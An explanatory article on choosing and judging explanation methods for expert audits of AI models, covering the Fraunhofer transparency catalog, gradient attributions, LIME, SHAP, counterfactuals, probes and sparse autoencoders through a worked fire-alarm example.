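# Choosing and judging explanation methods for expert-level transparency of AI decisions

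## What transparency for experts means

Transparency for experts is the degree to which the people who build, assess or audit an AI system can find out how it arrives at its outputs. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but in machine learning a training program fits a mathematical function, the model, to a large number of past cases, and nobody writes the rules down. Experts need transparency because such a model may do well in tests and still depend on something irrelevant. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case in which researchers noticed that their X-ray model was reacting to the word "portable" in the image, which referred to the X-ray machine rather than the patient.

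*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is a catalog for assessing AI applications. It sets requirements for transparency for experts, which it treats as a separate risk area. The catalog is meant for developers, assessors and auditors, and appeared in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023.

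### The parts of a model

A feature is one piece of a model's input, such as a temperature, an applicant's age, or the brightness of a pixel. A score is the number the model returns. The decision usually depends on whether the score is above a threshold, which is set by a person rather than learned in training. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a threshold of 0.8 turns a score of 0.9 into a positive prediction and a score of 0.7 into a negative one.

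A neural network computes its score with many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and sends the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Take a neuron that receives three features with the values 1, 2 and 3, and give it the weights 2, 1 and −2 and a constant of zero:

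2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + (−2) × 3 = −2

A common activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an input of −2, it gives 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12. The neuron then passes 0.12, rather than −2, to the next layer, which is also the last step in Google's illustration of a neuron. A layer is a row of neurons that work side by side. Hidden layers are the ones between the input and the output, and a deep network has more than one of them.

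A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which a result changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The sigmoid's slope at −2 is about 0.105, and multiplying this by the three weights gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the features: 0.21, 0.105 and −0.21. Raising the third feature from 3 to 3.1 therefore lowers the activation by about 0.02. Training programs use the gradient of the error with respect to the weights to determine which weights to raise and which to lower. Many explanation methods instead keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of the score with respect to the features.

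An auditor with full access can read every weight and activation in a model. But as Poretschkin and colleagues observe, one can follow the computation as an algorithm and still not know how its steps relate to human concepts. Such a model is called a black box. Rudin also uses the term for a model whose owner keeps it secret, even if the model is simple.

### Experts, users and affected persons

The catalog distinguishes experts from users, who work with a system, and from affected persons, who are subject to its decisions. These categories depend on a person's relation to the system and have little to do with education. A doctor who consults a diagnostic system is a user, and the patient is an affected person. The expert is the engineer who trained the model, or the assessor who has to judge whether it is fit for the hospital. Poretschkin and colleagues note that a heat map of the blood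 values that mattered most to a diagnosis can help the doctor but will make nothing clearer to most patients.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, divide the research field along a similar line. They call explanations for customers and patients BLUE and explanations for developers and auditors RED, after the defending and attacking teams in IT security. BLUE explanations have to be simple, and people read them while the system is in use. RED explanations are useful mainly during training. They can be long and technical because their readers can follow them, but they have to be faithful to the model. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make much the same observation in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US standards institute NIST. They expect a system builder to want help with debugging and a regulator to ask whether the system meets a rule. They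 add that detail that makes an explanation more accurate can leave other readers unable to understand it.

The purpose of an explanation matters most when the explanation reveals a flaw in the system. Such an explanation fails if it was meant to win a customer's trust, but it may be the most useful one an auditor sees.

This vocabulary is not settled. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU AI Act and a Fraunhofer IAIS guideline. Almost all of them contain transparency requirements, but they differ on what information must be given and to whom. Definitions of individual terms also vary. In the catalog, "interpretability" means understanding the model as a whole and "explainability" means understanding one output. Rudin uses "interpretable" only for models with a deliberately restricted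 form, and considers "explanation" a misleading name for accounts of other models.

### Four purposes

Poretschkin and colleagues want experts to use introspective methods, which are technical methods that derive an explanation from the model itself, for four purposes. The first is to make decisions transparent by tracing an output back to whatever produced it, as an investigator would want to do after a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The second is to make outputs plausible by checking them against existing knowledge of the subject. Their example is a flood forecast, which experts can compare with simple physical relationships. The third is to test the system's inherent logic, which goes further than checking outputs because a model can reach the right output by an unsound route. The fourth is to uncover the causes of errors, including systematic weaknesses, which are whole groups of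 inputs on which the model does badly. For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a red sweater may miss others dressed the same way.

A model's diagnoses can be plausible even when its logic is flawed, for example when it reacts to the word "portable". When an explanation looks wrong to a medical specialist, the method may have failed, or it may have accurately described a bad model. Biecek and Samek therefore warn against grading methods by how well their results agree with a specialist's expectations. An expert who cannot vouch for the method cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault, so the catalog contains requirements for the methods as well as for the systems.

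### What the catalog requires of a method and its results

| Property | Required of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and level of detail | Method | Does the method give the degree of transparency that the application needs? |
| Depth | Method | Does the explanation reach intermediate results inside the model, or only the final output? |
| Breadth | Method | Does every output need an explanation, or only some of them? |
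| Time frame | Method | How soon must the explanation be available? |
| Cost | Method | How much effort does it take to put the method to work? |
| Stability | Results | Do similar cases receive similar explanations? |
| Relation to confidence | Results | Does the accuracy of the explanation rise and fall with the model's confidence? |
| Comprehensibility | Results | Can experts understand the explanation, as tests with people confirm? |
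| Weighting of statements | Results | How much confidence does each statement in the explanation deserve? |
| Fidelity | Results | How far is the prediction that the explanation suggests from the model's actual prediction? |

The catalog's example is a heat map that marks the image regions behind a classification. Similar images should yield similar maps. If someone distorts the image, the model's confidence and the strength of the map should drop together.

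Some of the terms have a second meaning elsewhere. Engineers measure the depth of a network by counting layers, so a network with five hidden layers and an output layer has a depth of six. The depth of an explanation is how far into those layers it reaches. Poretschkin and colleagues list computing effort under the name "complexity". Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* treats the computing effort of a method and the comprehensibility of its explanations as different properties. It gives size as one way to measure comprehensibility, for instance by counting rules or features with a non-zero weight. The catalog's list has no separate entry for size, so a long explanation can still meet all the listed criteria.

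Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model, and the model can be wrong. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. An explanation can correctly describe how a model reached an incorrect decision, which is what someone looking for errors needs. Molnar ranks fidelity among the most important properties and regards an explanation without it as useless for explaining the model. He also notes that any of the listed properties is difficult to assess because real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations. Experts therefore have to rely on indirect signs of quality.

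### Methods, readable models and self-reports

The catalog's introspective methods are tools that an expert applies to a model from outside, by varying its inputs or examining its internal computation. But the word "introspective" can suggest a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree with a few branches, which is its own explanation. It can also suggest a model's account of itself, as when a language model writes out reasons for its answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) caution in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such reasons may be plausible but unconnected to the computation that produced the answer, so the expert has to check them like any other output.

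Readable models raise an obvious objection to the whole enterprise. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build them in the first place and stop attaching explanations to black boxes. The best-known example in the paper is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. That is the entire model. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

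(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use widely and that takes more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that long forms breed mistakes. With one typing error per hundred entries, nearly three in four forms of 130 entries would contain at least one.

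Rudin sees little difference in accuracy between complicated and simple models when the data are tables of meaningful features, and a readable model helps its makers find faults in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison of models for predicting criminal recidivism, in which readable models did just as well as complicated ones.

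Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be wholly faithful to a model, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may use different features. For example, it could reproduce a risk score using race when the score itself uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

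These are good arguments for tabular data, but the COMPAS comparison is less relevant to neural networks than its fame suggests. No machine learning algorithm produced COMPAS. Rudin reads its documentation as showing that people could interpret the score if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it is secret. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, judge the classic readable models insufficient for complex language tasks and describe analysis after training as the default for complex networks. Biecek and Samek say a model can become difficult to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and they object to the idea that a "transparent" model is free of faults because people can read it.

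Developers have begun to build some readability into large networks. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, with an added layer of concepts that people can understand. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The contributions from the concept layer to the output add up exactly. But a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, still converts the text into concepts, and part of the prediction bypasses the named concepts, so an auditor would still have a lot to examine, though less than usual.

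Large neural networks are in use, and somebody has to check them. Biecek and Samek reply to Rudin that the criticism applies to explanations that make a model seem justified, but not to those that experts use to find faults, which they would apply to every kind of model. Rudin comes close to agreeing, commenting that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem with the X-ray model. This leaves little disagreement about what developers should do if they have yet to choose a model. It makes sense for them to try an interpretable model and keep it if it performs as well as the alternative, and Poretschkin and colleagues require developers who use no interpretable model to give their reasons. An assessor who receives a finished network doesn't have that choice and must examine the network as it is.

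The explanation methods go out of date faster than any other part of the catalog. Poretschkin and colleagues call their overview of the field a snapshot, and they want assessors to look up the state of the art for each assessment. Their list of possible approaches includes heat maps, sensitivity analyses and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single decision. It does not include sparse autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues count among the tools for examining language models in 2026. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that represent a model's internal activity as a few active features.

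## Explaining a decision by its inputs

Most explanation methods in everyday use relate a model's output to its inputs without describing the steps in between. Many return attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. "Contributed" can mean several things, and each method defines it with its own formula. A fire alarm with two sensors illustrates the differences and is simple enough to work through by hand.

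The alarm takes a smoke reading and a heat reading, each between 0 and 1, and its score is the larger of the two:

score = max(smoke, heat)

Both sensors now read 1, so the score is 1. Several methods explain this score by comparing the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. Here the baseline is 0 for both sensors. Setting each sensor to either its reading or its baseline gives four cases, and the score is 0 when both sensors read 0 and 1 in the other three. This model is simple enough to understand without help, so it is easy to check each explanation against how the model works.

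### Gradients and heat maps

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score with respect to the features. For an image, this gives one slope per pixel, which can be shown as colours in a heat map. Some maps show each pixel's slope multiplied by its value, much as practitioners check a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature.

A gradient only describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this is a problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU is an activation function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a heat map would show x as irrelevant, although the score depends only on x.

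If smoke reads 1 and heat reads 0.9, the alarm's gradient is 1 for smoke and 0 for heat. When both read 1, the function has a kink and no gradient exists, but software returns one anyway. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, the documentation says that *torch.amax* splits the gradient evenly between tied values. torch.max passes it all to one of them when it works along a single axis. In the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, where both inputs are 1, torch.max gives 0.5 and 0.5, and Python's built-in max gives 1 and 0. A reply advises programmers not to rely on this behaviour. One can also write the maximum as ReLU(smoke − heat) + heat. If the software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, the gradient is then 0 for smoke and 1 for heat, so three ways of coding the same alarm produce three different heat maps.

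Gradient methods work only on models that have gradients, and an expert usually needs the model's weights to compute them. In 2026 practitioners often use smoothed versions. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input, and the experiments in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) use 20 copies. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, list heat maps and Grad-CAM among the methods for medical imaging. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer to draw a coarser map. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the prediction backwards through the layers and gives more relevance to neurons that contributed more, according to *New Whitepaper on XAI* from the research institute BIFOLD. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute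 the same function.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and collects the gradient along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. They are meant to show how this difference divides among the features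 if they all move from baseline to input together and in proportion.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually give a sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up and to use more steps if they do not.

The baseline is the main hidden choice. Sundararajan and colleagues want one that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. But a pixel that is black in the input is identical to a black baseline, so its attribution is zero whatever the model does with it. An image of random noise would also carry no signal but would give different attributions. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any text.

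The straight line is also a choice. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, points out that the attribution is still zero if the whole line runs through a flat region. *IG2* (2024) gives an example similar to the alarm, max(x₁, x₂ − 1) with both inputs at 3 and a baseline of zero. x₁ is larger than x₂ − 1 all along the line, so x₂ gets no credit. The paper calls this counterintuitive and gives x₂ some credit by changing both the path and the baseline. Researchers continue to propose new paths, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). All of these paths satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot show which one is right. The straight-line version remains common, and the experiments in *Uncertainty Gating* use it with 50 steps and a baseline of zero.

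Integrated gradients are undefined for the alarm. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses this same case, the maximum of two inputs at 1 with a baseline of zero, to show that the method can be undefined. The two readings are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the inputs, so the maximum has no gradient anywhere on it. A program will still return 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0, depending on how it treats ties. Both pairs add up to 1, so the recommended check does not reveal the problem.

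A different baseline removes the tie. If the alarm hangs in a kitchen where the heat sensor normally reads 0.6, the baseline could be smoke 0 and heat 0.6. Heat is then larger than smoke until the end of the line, so heat gets the whole 0.4 rise in the score and smoke gets 0.

### Local surrogates

LIME treats the model as a black box and imitates it near one input. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining finished models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for any classifier. It first divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies of the input with some of the parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches, and records the model's score for each copy. Finally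 it fits a simple model g to these scores, choosing the g that minimises

misfit(f, g, near x) + complexity(g)

The misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors:

misfit = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy z and the original x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy that differs a lot from the original has a low weight π. For a linear g, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K words or patches by setting the complexity to zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for more.

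One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time. The method's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

A LIME explanation claims that, among the simple models allowed, g fits the model's scores best in the chosen neighbourhood. This is a statement about an average over many altered inputs, and it can be wrong for the input it is supposed to explain. Take all four cases of the alarm and give them equal weight. The best linear fit is

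0.25 + 0.5 × smoke + 0.5 × heat

When both sensors are off, the surrogate predicts 0.25 instead of 0. With one sensor on, it predicts 0.75 instead of 1, and with both on it predicts 1.25, above the alarm's maximum of 1. All four errors are 0.25 in size, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations of the true scores from their mean add up to 0.75, so the surrogate explains 67% of the variance. Ribeiro and colleagues note that one can estimate this fit from the same samples and show it to the reader. An expert should ask for it, because the two slopes don't show the error.

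LIME normally weights cases unequally, and the slopes depend on the weights. If a case with one sensor off counts a quarter as much as the original, and a case with both off counts a sixteenth as much (a σ of about 0.85), both slopes fall to 0.2 and the surrogate predicts 1.04 for the original case. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the slopes approach 0, which is correct in one sense, because switching off one sensor makes no difference to this alarm. The same model and readings can therefore give an attribution of 0.5, 0.2 or nearly 0, depending only on σ.

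The division into parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro", which no set of image patches can explain. Users of LIME must also choose which model output the surrogate should fit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares fitting probabilities with fitting logits, the unbounded scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. A straight line suits logits better, but its slopes then no longer describe changes in probability. For numerical features, a slope alone does not give the feature's contribution, so *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) multiplies each slope by the feature's value and calls the variant LIME × Input.

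LIME needs only the model's outputs, but many of them. A typical setting in 2026, used in *Uncertainty Gating*, is to generate 5,000 altered copies of the input per explanation and show the reader the ten largest attributions. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different result.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley's formula from 1953 divides the winnings of a team among its members. To apply it to a model, one treats the features as the members and the score as the winnings. For a set of features S, let v(S) be the score when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

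φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fractions are easier to understand as a procedure. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the score changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. In the alarm, whichever sensor comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each sensor comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

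Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier methods together under the name SHAP. They showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. They also showed that one can obtain Shapley values from a LIME fit by choosing the weights correctly. The two cases with all features on and all features off get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the model there. For the alarm, this gives

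0 + 0.5 × smoke + 0.5 × heat

The line is now exact when both sensors are on, but it predicts 0.5 instead of 1 when only one is. Its slopes happen to match those of the equal-weight surrogate, but the two methods are not interchangeable. If the alarm takes the maximum of three readings, each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/3, while each slope of the equal-weight surrogate is 1/4.

A feature's Shapley value can differ from the amount by which the score would fall without that feature, though people easily confuse the two. In the alarm example, removing either sensor alone leaves the score at 1. The mismatch is worse in an example from Lundberg and Lee, where a sickness score is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 5 with one of them, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is +1, the average of the 5 points it adds when it comes first and the 3 it takes away when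 it comes second. Yet curing one symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5.

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with human judgment on a problem much like the alarm. Three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together received $1 for each correct answer by the best of them. Shapley values give the men $3, $2 and $0, whereas integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all $5 to the first. When 52 people were asked to divide the money, their answers agreed far better with SHAP than with LIME or the older method DeepLIFT. This shows what people consider a fair division, but an auditor may want to know something else. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, over the minimum of two inputs, and call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

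The largest hidden choice is in v(S). Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to put something in its place. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, distinguish three ways of doing this:

- Baseline: the missing features take fixed values. With the kitchen baseline of smoke 0 and heat 0.6, each of the alarm's sensors gets 0.2.
- Random baseline: the values come from a randomly chosen record, and v(S) is the average over many records.
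- Conditional: v(S) is the average score over only those records that agree with the input on the features in S.

The results can differ a great deal. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version still gave credit to the other seven, because one feature of a patient helps predict the others, while the baseline version gave them zero. The conditional version could therefore raise a false alarm when someone checks whether a model uses a forbidden feature. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof does not help here, since it applies only after someone has chosen v. The July 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still lists the choice of v as having a substantial effect on the attributions.

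An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of features, which means 1,024 sets for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this using only the model's outputs. In *Uncertainty Gating*, it fills in missing features from 100 background records, so the explanation depends partly on which records are chosen. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) choose each new set based on the scores so far. Given the same total time, their method beats the best fixed schemes if the model takes at least a tenth of a second per score and a few thousand scores are enough.

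TreeSHAP quickly computes exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees, but it needs access to the trees themselves. TreeSHAP matters because these models are common and have no useful gradients. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting, which usually produces a collection of decision trees, was the most common model type, with 32% of all uses. Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explanation method, and the most popular were general rankings of features (72%) and SHAP (64%). *XposedMIA* (2026) notes that Amazon offers SHAP in its cloud service SageMaker Clarify.

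### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a change, they look for an input x′ that minimises

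λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures how far x′ is from the actual input x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

The result depends on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network made a below-average prediction. The researchers asked what would have made the prediction average. With the ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and being white. When they instead divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and the student still had to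 be white. The second answer is more realistic, but the formula does not suit every feature. A smoke sensor that reads 0 in most records has a median absolute deviation of 0, and the formula would require dividing by it.

Both answers show that the network uses race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network made those predictions. As Wachter and colleagues warn, a feature's absence from the counterfactuals does not show that the model does not use it, so an auditor cannot clear the model on that basis.

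The alarm's score drops to 0 only when both sensors are off. Anyone can check that this change works by giving the alarm the changed inputs. It is harder to check that no smaller change would work. With two sensors, one can try every combination, but *XposedMIA* notes that practical programs do not necessarily find the smallest change. Several changes may also be equally good, and Wachter and colleagues recommend presenting a varied set. *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes DiCE, a program that searches for such changes, among five widely used explanation methods. For images, a program called SEDC looks for regions that change the classification when altered.

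A search for counterfactuals can work with a model's outputs alone, though Wachter and colleagues used gradients to speed it up. The method therefore suits bought-in systems, which account for a third of all uses in the Bank of England's survey. But Wachter and colleagues designed it for people affected by decisions, and wanted to spare companies from disclosing how their models work. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems, counts this as a limitation for audits that require full transparency.

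### Comparing the answers

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the alarm | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change when one reading changes slightly? | None; software returns 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | How does the rise from the baseline divide if both readings rise together? | None; software returns the same pairs | Gradients |
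| Linear surrogate, equal weights | Which line comes closest to the score in all four cases? | 0.25 + 0.5 × smoke + 0.5 × heat | Outputs |
| Shapley values | How much does a sensor add on average if the sensors come on in random order? | 0.5 for each | Outputs; the trees for TreeSHAP |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that brings the score to 0? | Switch off both sensors | Outputs |

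The answers do not contradict each other, because each is correct for its own question. The trouble starts when an expert has a question that none of the methods was built to answer. Suppose an inspector needs to know whether the alarm still works if one sensor fails. The inspector has three alarms with different rules, and all of them give a score of 1 when both sensors read 1:

| | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
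|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Slopes of the equal-weight surrogate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Intercept of the surrogate | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Variance that the surrogate explains | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Change that brings the score to 0 | Both sensors off | Both sensors off | Either sensor off |
| Score if one sensor fails and reads 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

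Three alarms that use the maximum, average and minimum of their sensor readings all get the same Shapley values and the same slopes from LIME's surrogate model. Yet one failed sensor doesn't affect the alarm that uses the maximum, and it silences the one that uses the minimum. A counterfactual explanation identifies the minimum but can't distinguish the maximum from the average. The surrogate's intercept distinguishes all three, but people who publish LIME explanations usually show only the slopes. The inspector would learn more by switching off one sensor and reading the score.

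## Depth of explanation inside the model

The attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals described so far have almost no depth because they do not describe what happens inside the model. Integrated gradients computes gradients through every layer, but its result only relates the inputs to a score. A deeper explanation describes something the model computes between input and output, and the deepest ones also describe how one intermediate result leads to the next.

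Depth matters because two models can give the same outputs by different computations. An engineer can build the fire alarm that takes the larger of its two readings with a single hidden neuron, in either of two ways:

Alarm A: neuron = ReLU(smoke − heat), score = neuron + heat

Alarm B: neuron = ReLU(heat − smoke), score = neuron + smoke

The two scores are equal for every pair of readings, so no method that works from outputs alone can tell the alarms apart. The difference appears when the neuron fails and always returns 0:

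| Smoke, heat | Score of either alarm when intact | Alarm A with a dead neuron | Alarm B with a dead neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alarm A now misses a fire that produces smoke but no heat, and alarm B misses one that produces heat but no smoke.

Someone who only wants to know how an intact alarm responds to its sensors does not need this depth of explanation. It becomes necessary when part of the network may change, for instance through compression or retraining, and when an assessor has to judge whether the model reaches its answers in a sound way. Real models also accept far more inputs than anyone can test. Two models that agree on the whole test set may disagree elsewhere, and examining their internal computation may reveal this before a failure does.

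Much of the recent research on depth concerns transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks work on each position separately and contain the hidden neurons. At the end, the model converts the stream into a logit for every token that could come next.

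### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that an expert trains to predict a property of the input from the activations in one layer. Training the probe does not change the model. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. If a probe predicts the property well on new cases, the layer contains information about that property.

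Whether the model uses the information is another matter. Suppose alarm A has a hidden layer of three neurons, and the last one is a spare that copies the smoke reading:

hidden layer = (ReLU(smoke − heat), heat, smoke)

score = 1 × first + 1 × second + 0 × third

A probe can predict the smoke reading perfectly, but only by using the spare neuron, which has no effect on the alarm. The other two neurons are not enough, because when heat reads 1 they have the same values with and without smoke.

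Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, adds a check on use. The expert collects examples of a concept, such as striped textures, along with unrelated examples, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. TCAV then asks whether the score for some class, such as "zebra", rises when the activations move slightly in that direction:

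sensitivity = (gradient of the score with respect to the activations) · (concept vector)

TCAV score = share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity

In the alarm with the spare neuron, the concept vector for smoke can be (0, 0, 1). Where smoke exceeds heat, the gradient of the score is (1, 1, 0), so the sensitivity is 0. This correctly shows that the score does not depend on the spare neuron. Smoke still affects the score through the first neuron, but an expert could easily take the zero to mean that the alarm does not respond to smoke.

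TCAV also assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this assumption. Hewitt trained a vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A direction labelled with one concept can therefore have effects that the label would not lead a reader to expect.

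### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce their own list. They rewrite a layer's activations x as a code f, which has many more entries than x but few that are not zero, and then rebuild the activations from the code:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + d

W, b, c, D and d are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is a direction, or feature, and the expert tries to name it by looking at the texts that make its entry in f large. The standard training objective is to minimise

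‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second is a penalty on activity in the code, weighted by λ.

Suppose two neurons have the activations 3 and 4, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild the activations exactly, but their entries add up to 7 and 5, so the second code, which uses only one feature, has the smaller penalty. If λ is 0.2, an entry of 4.9 is slightly better than 5, because it adds 0.01 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by 0.02. The autoencoder uses (0.6, 0.8) because this reduces the penalty, so its use is not direct evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

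The part of x that the code does not reconstruct also remains unexplained. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a normalised squared error of 0.21 in experiments on a language model, so the features did not capture a considerable part of the activity. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can even return plausible features for networks with random weights.

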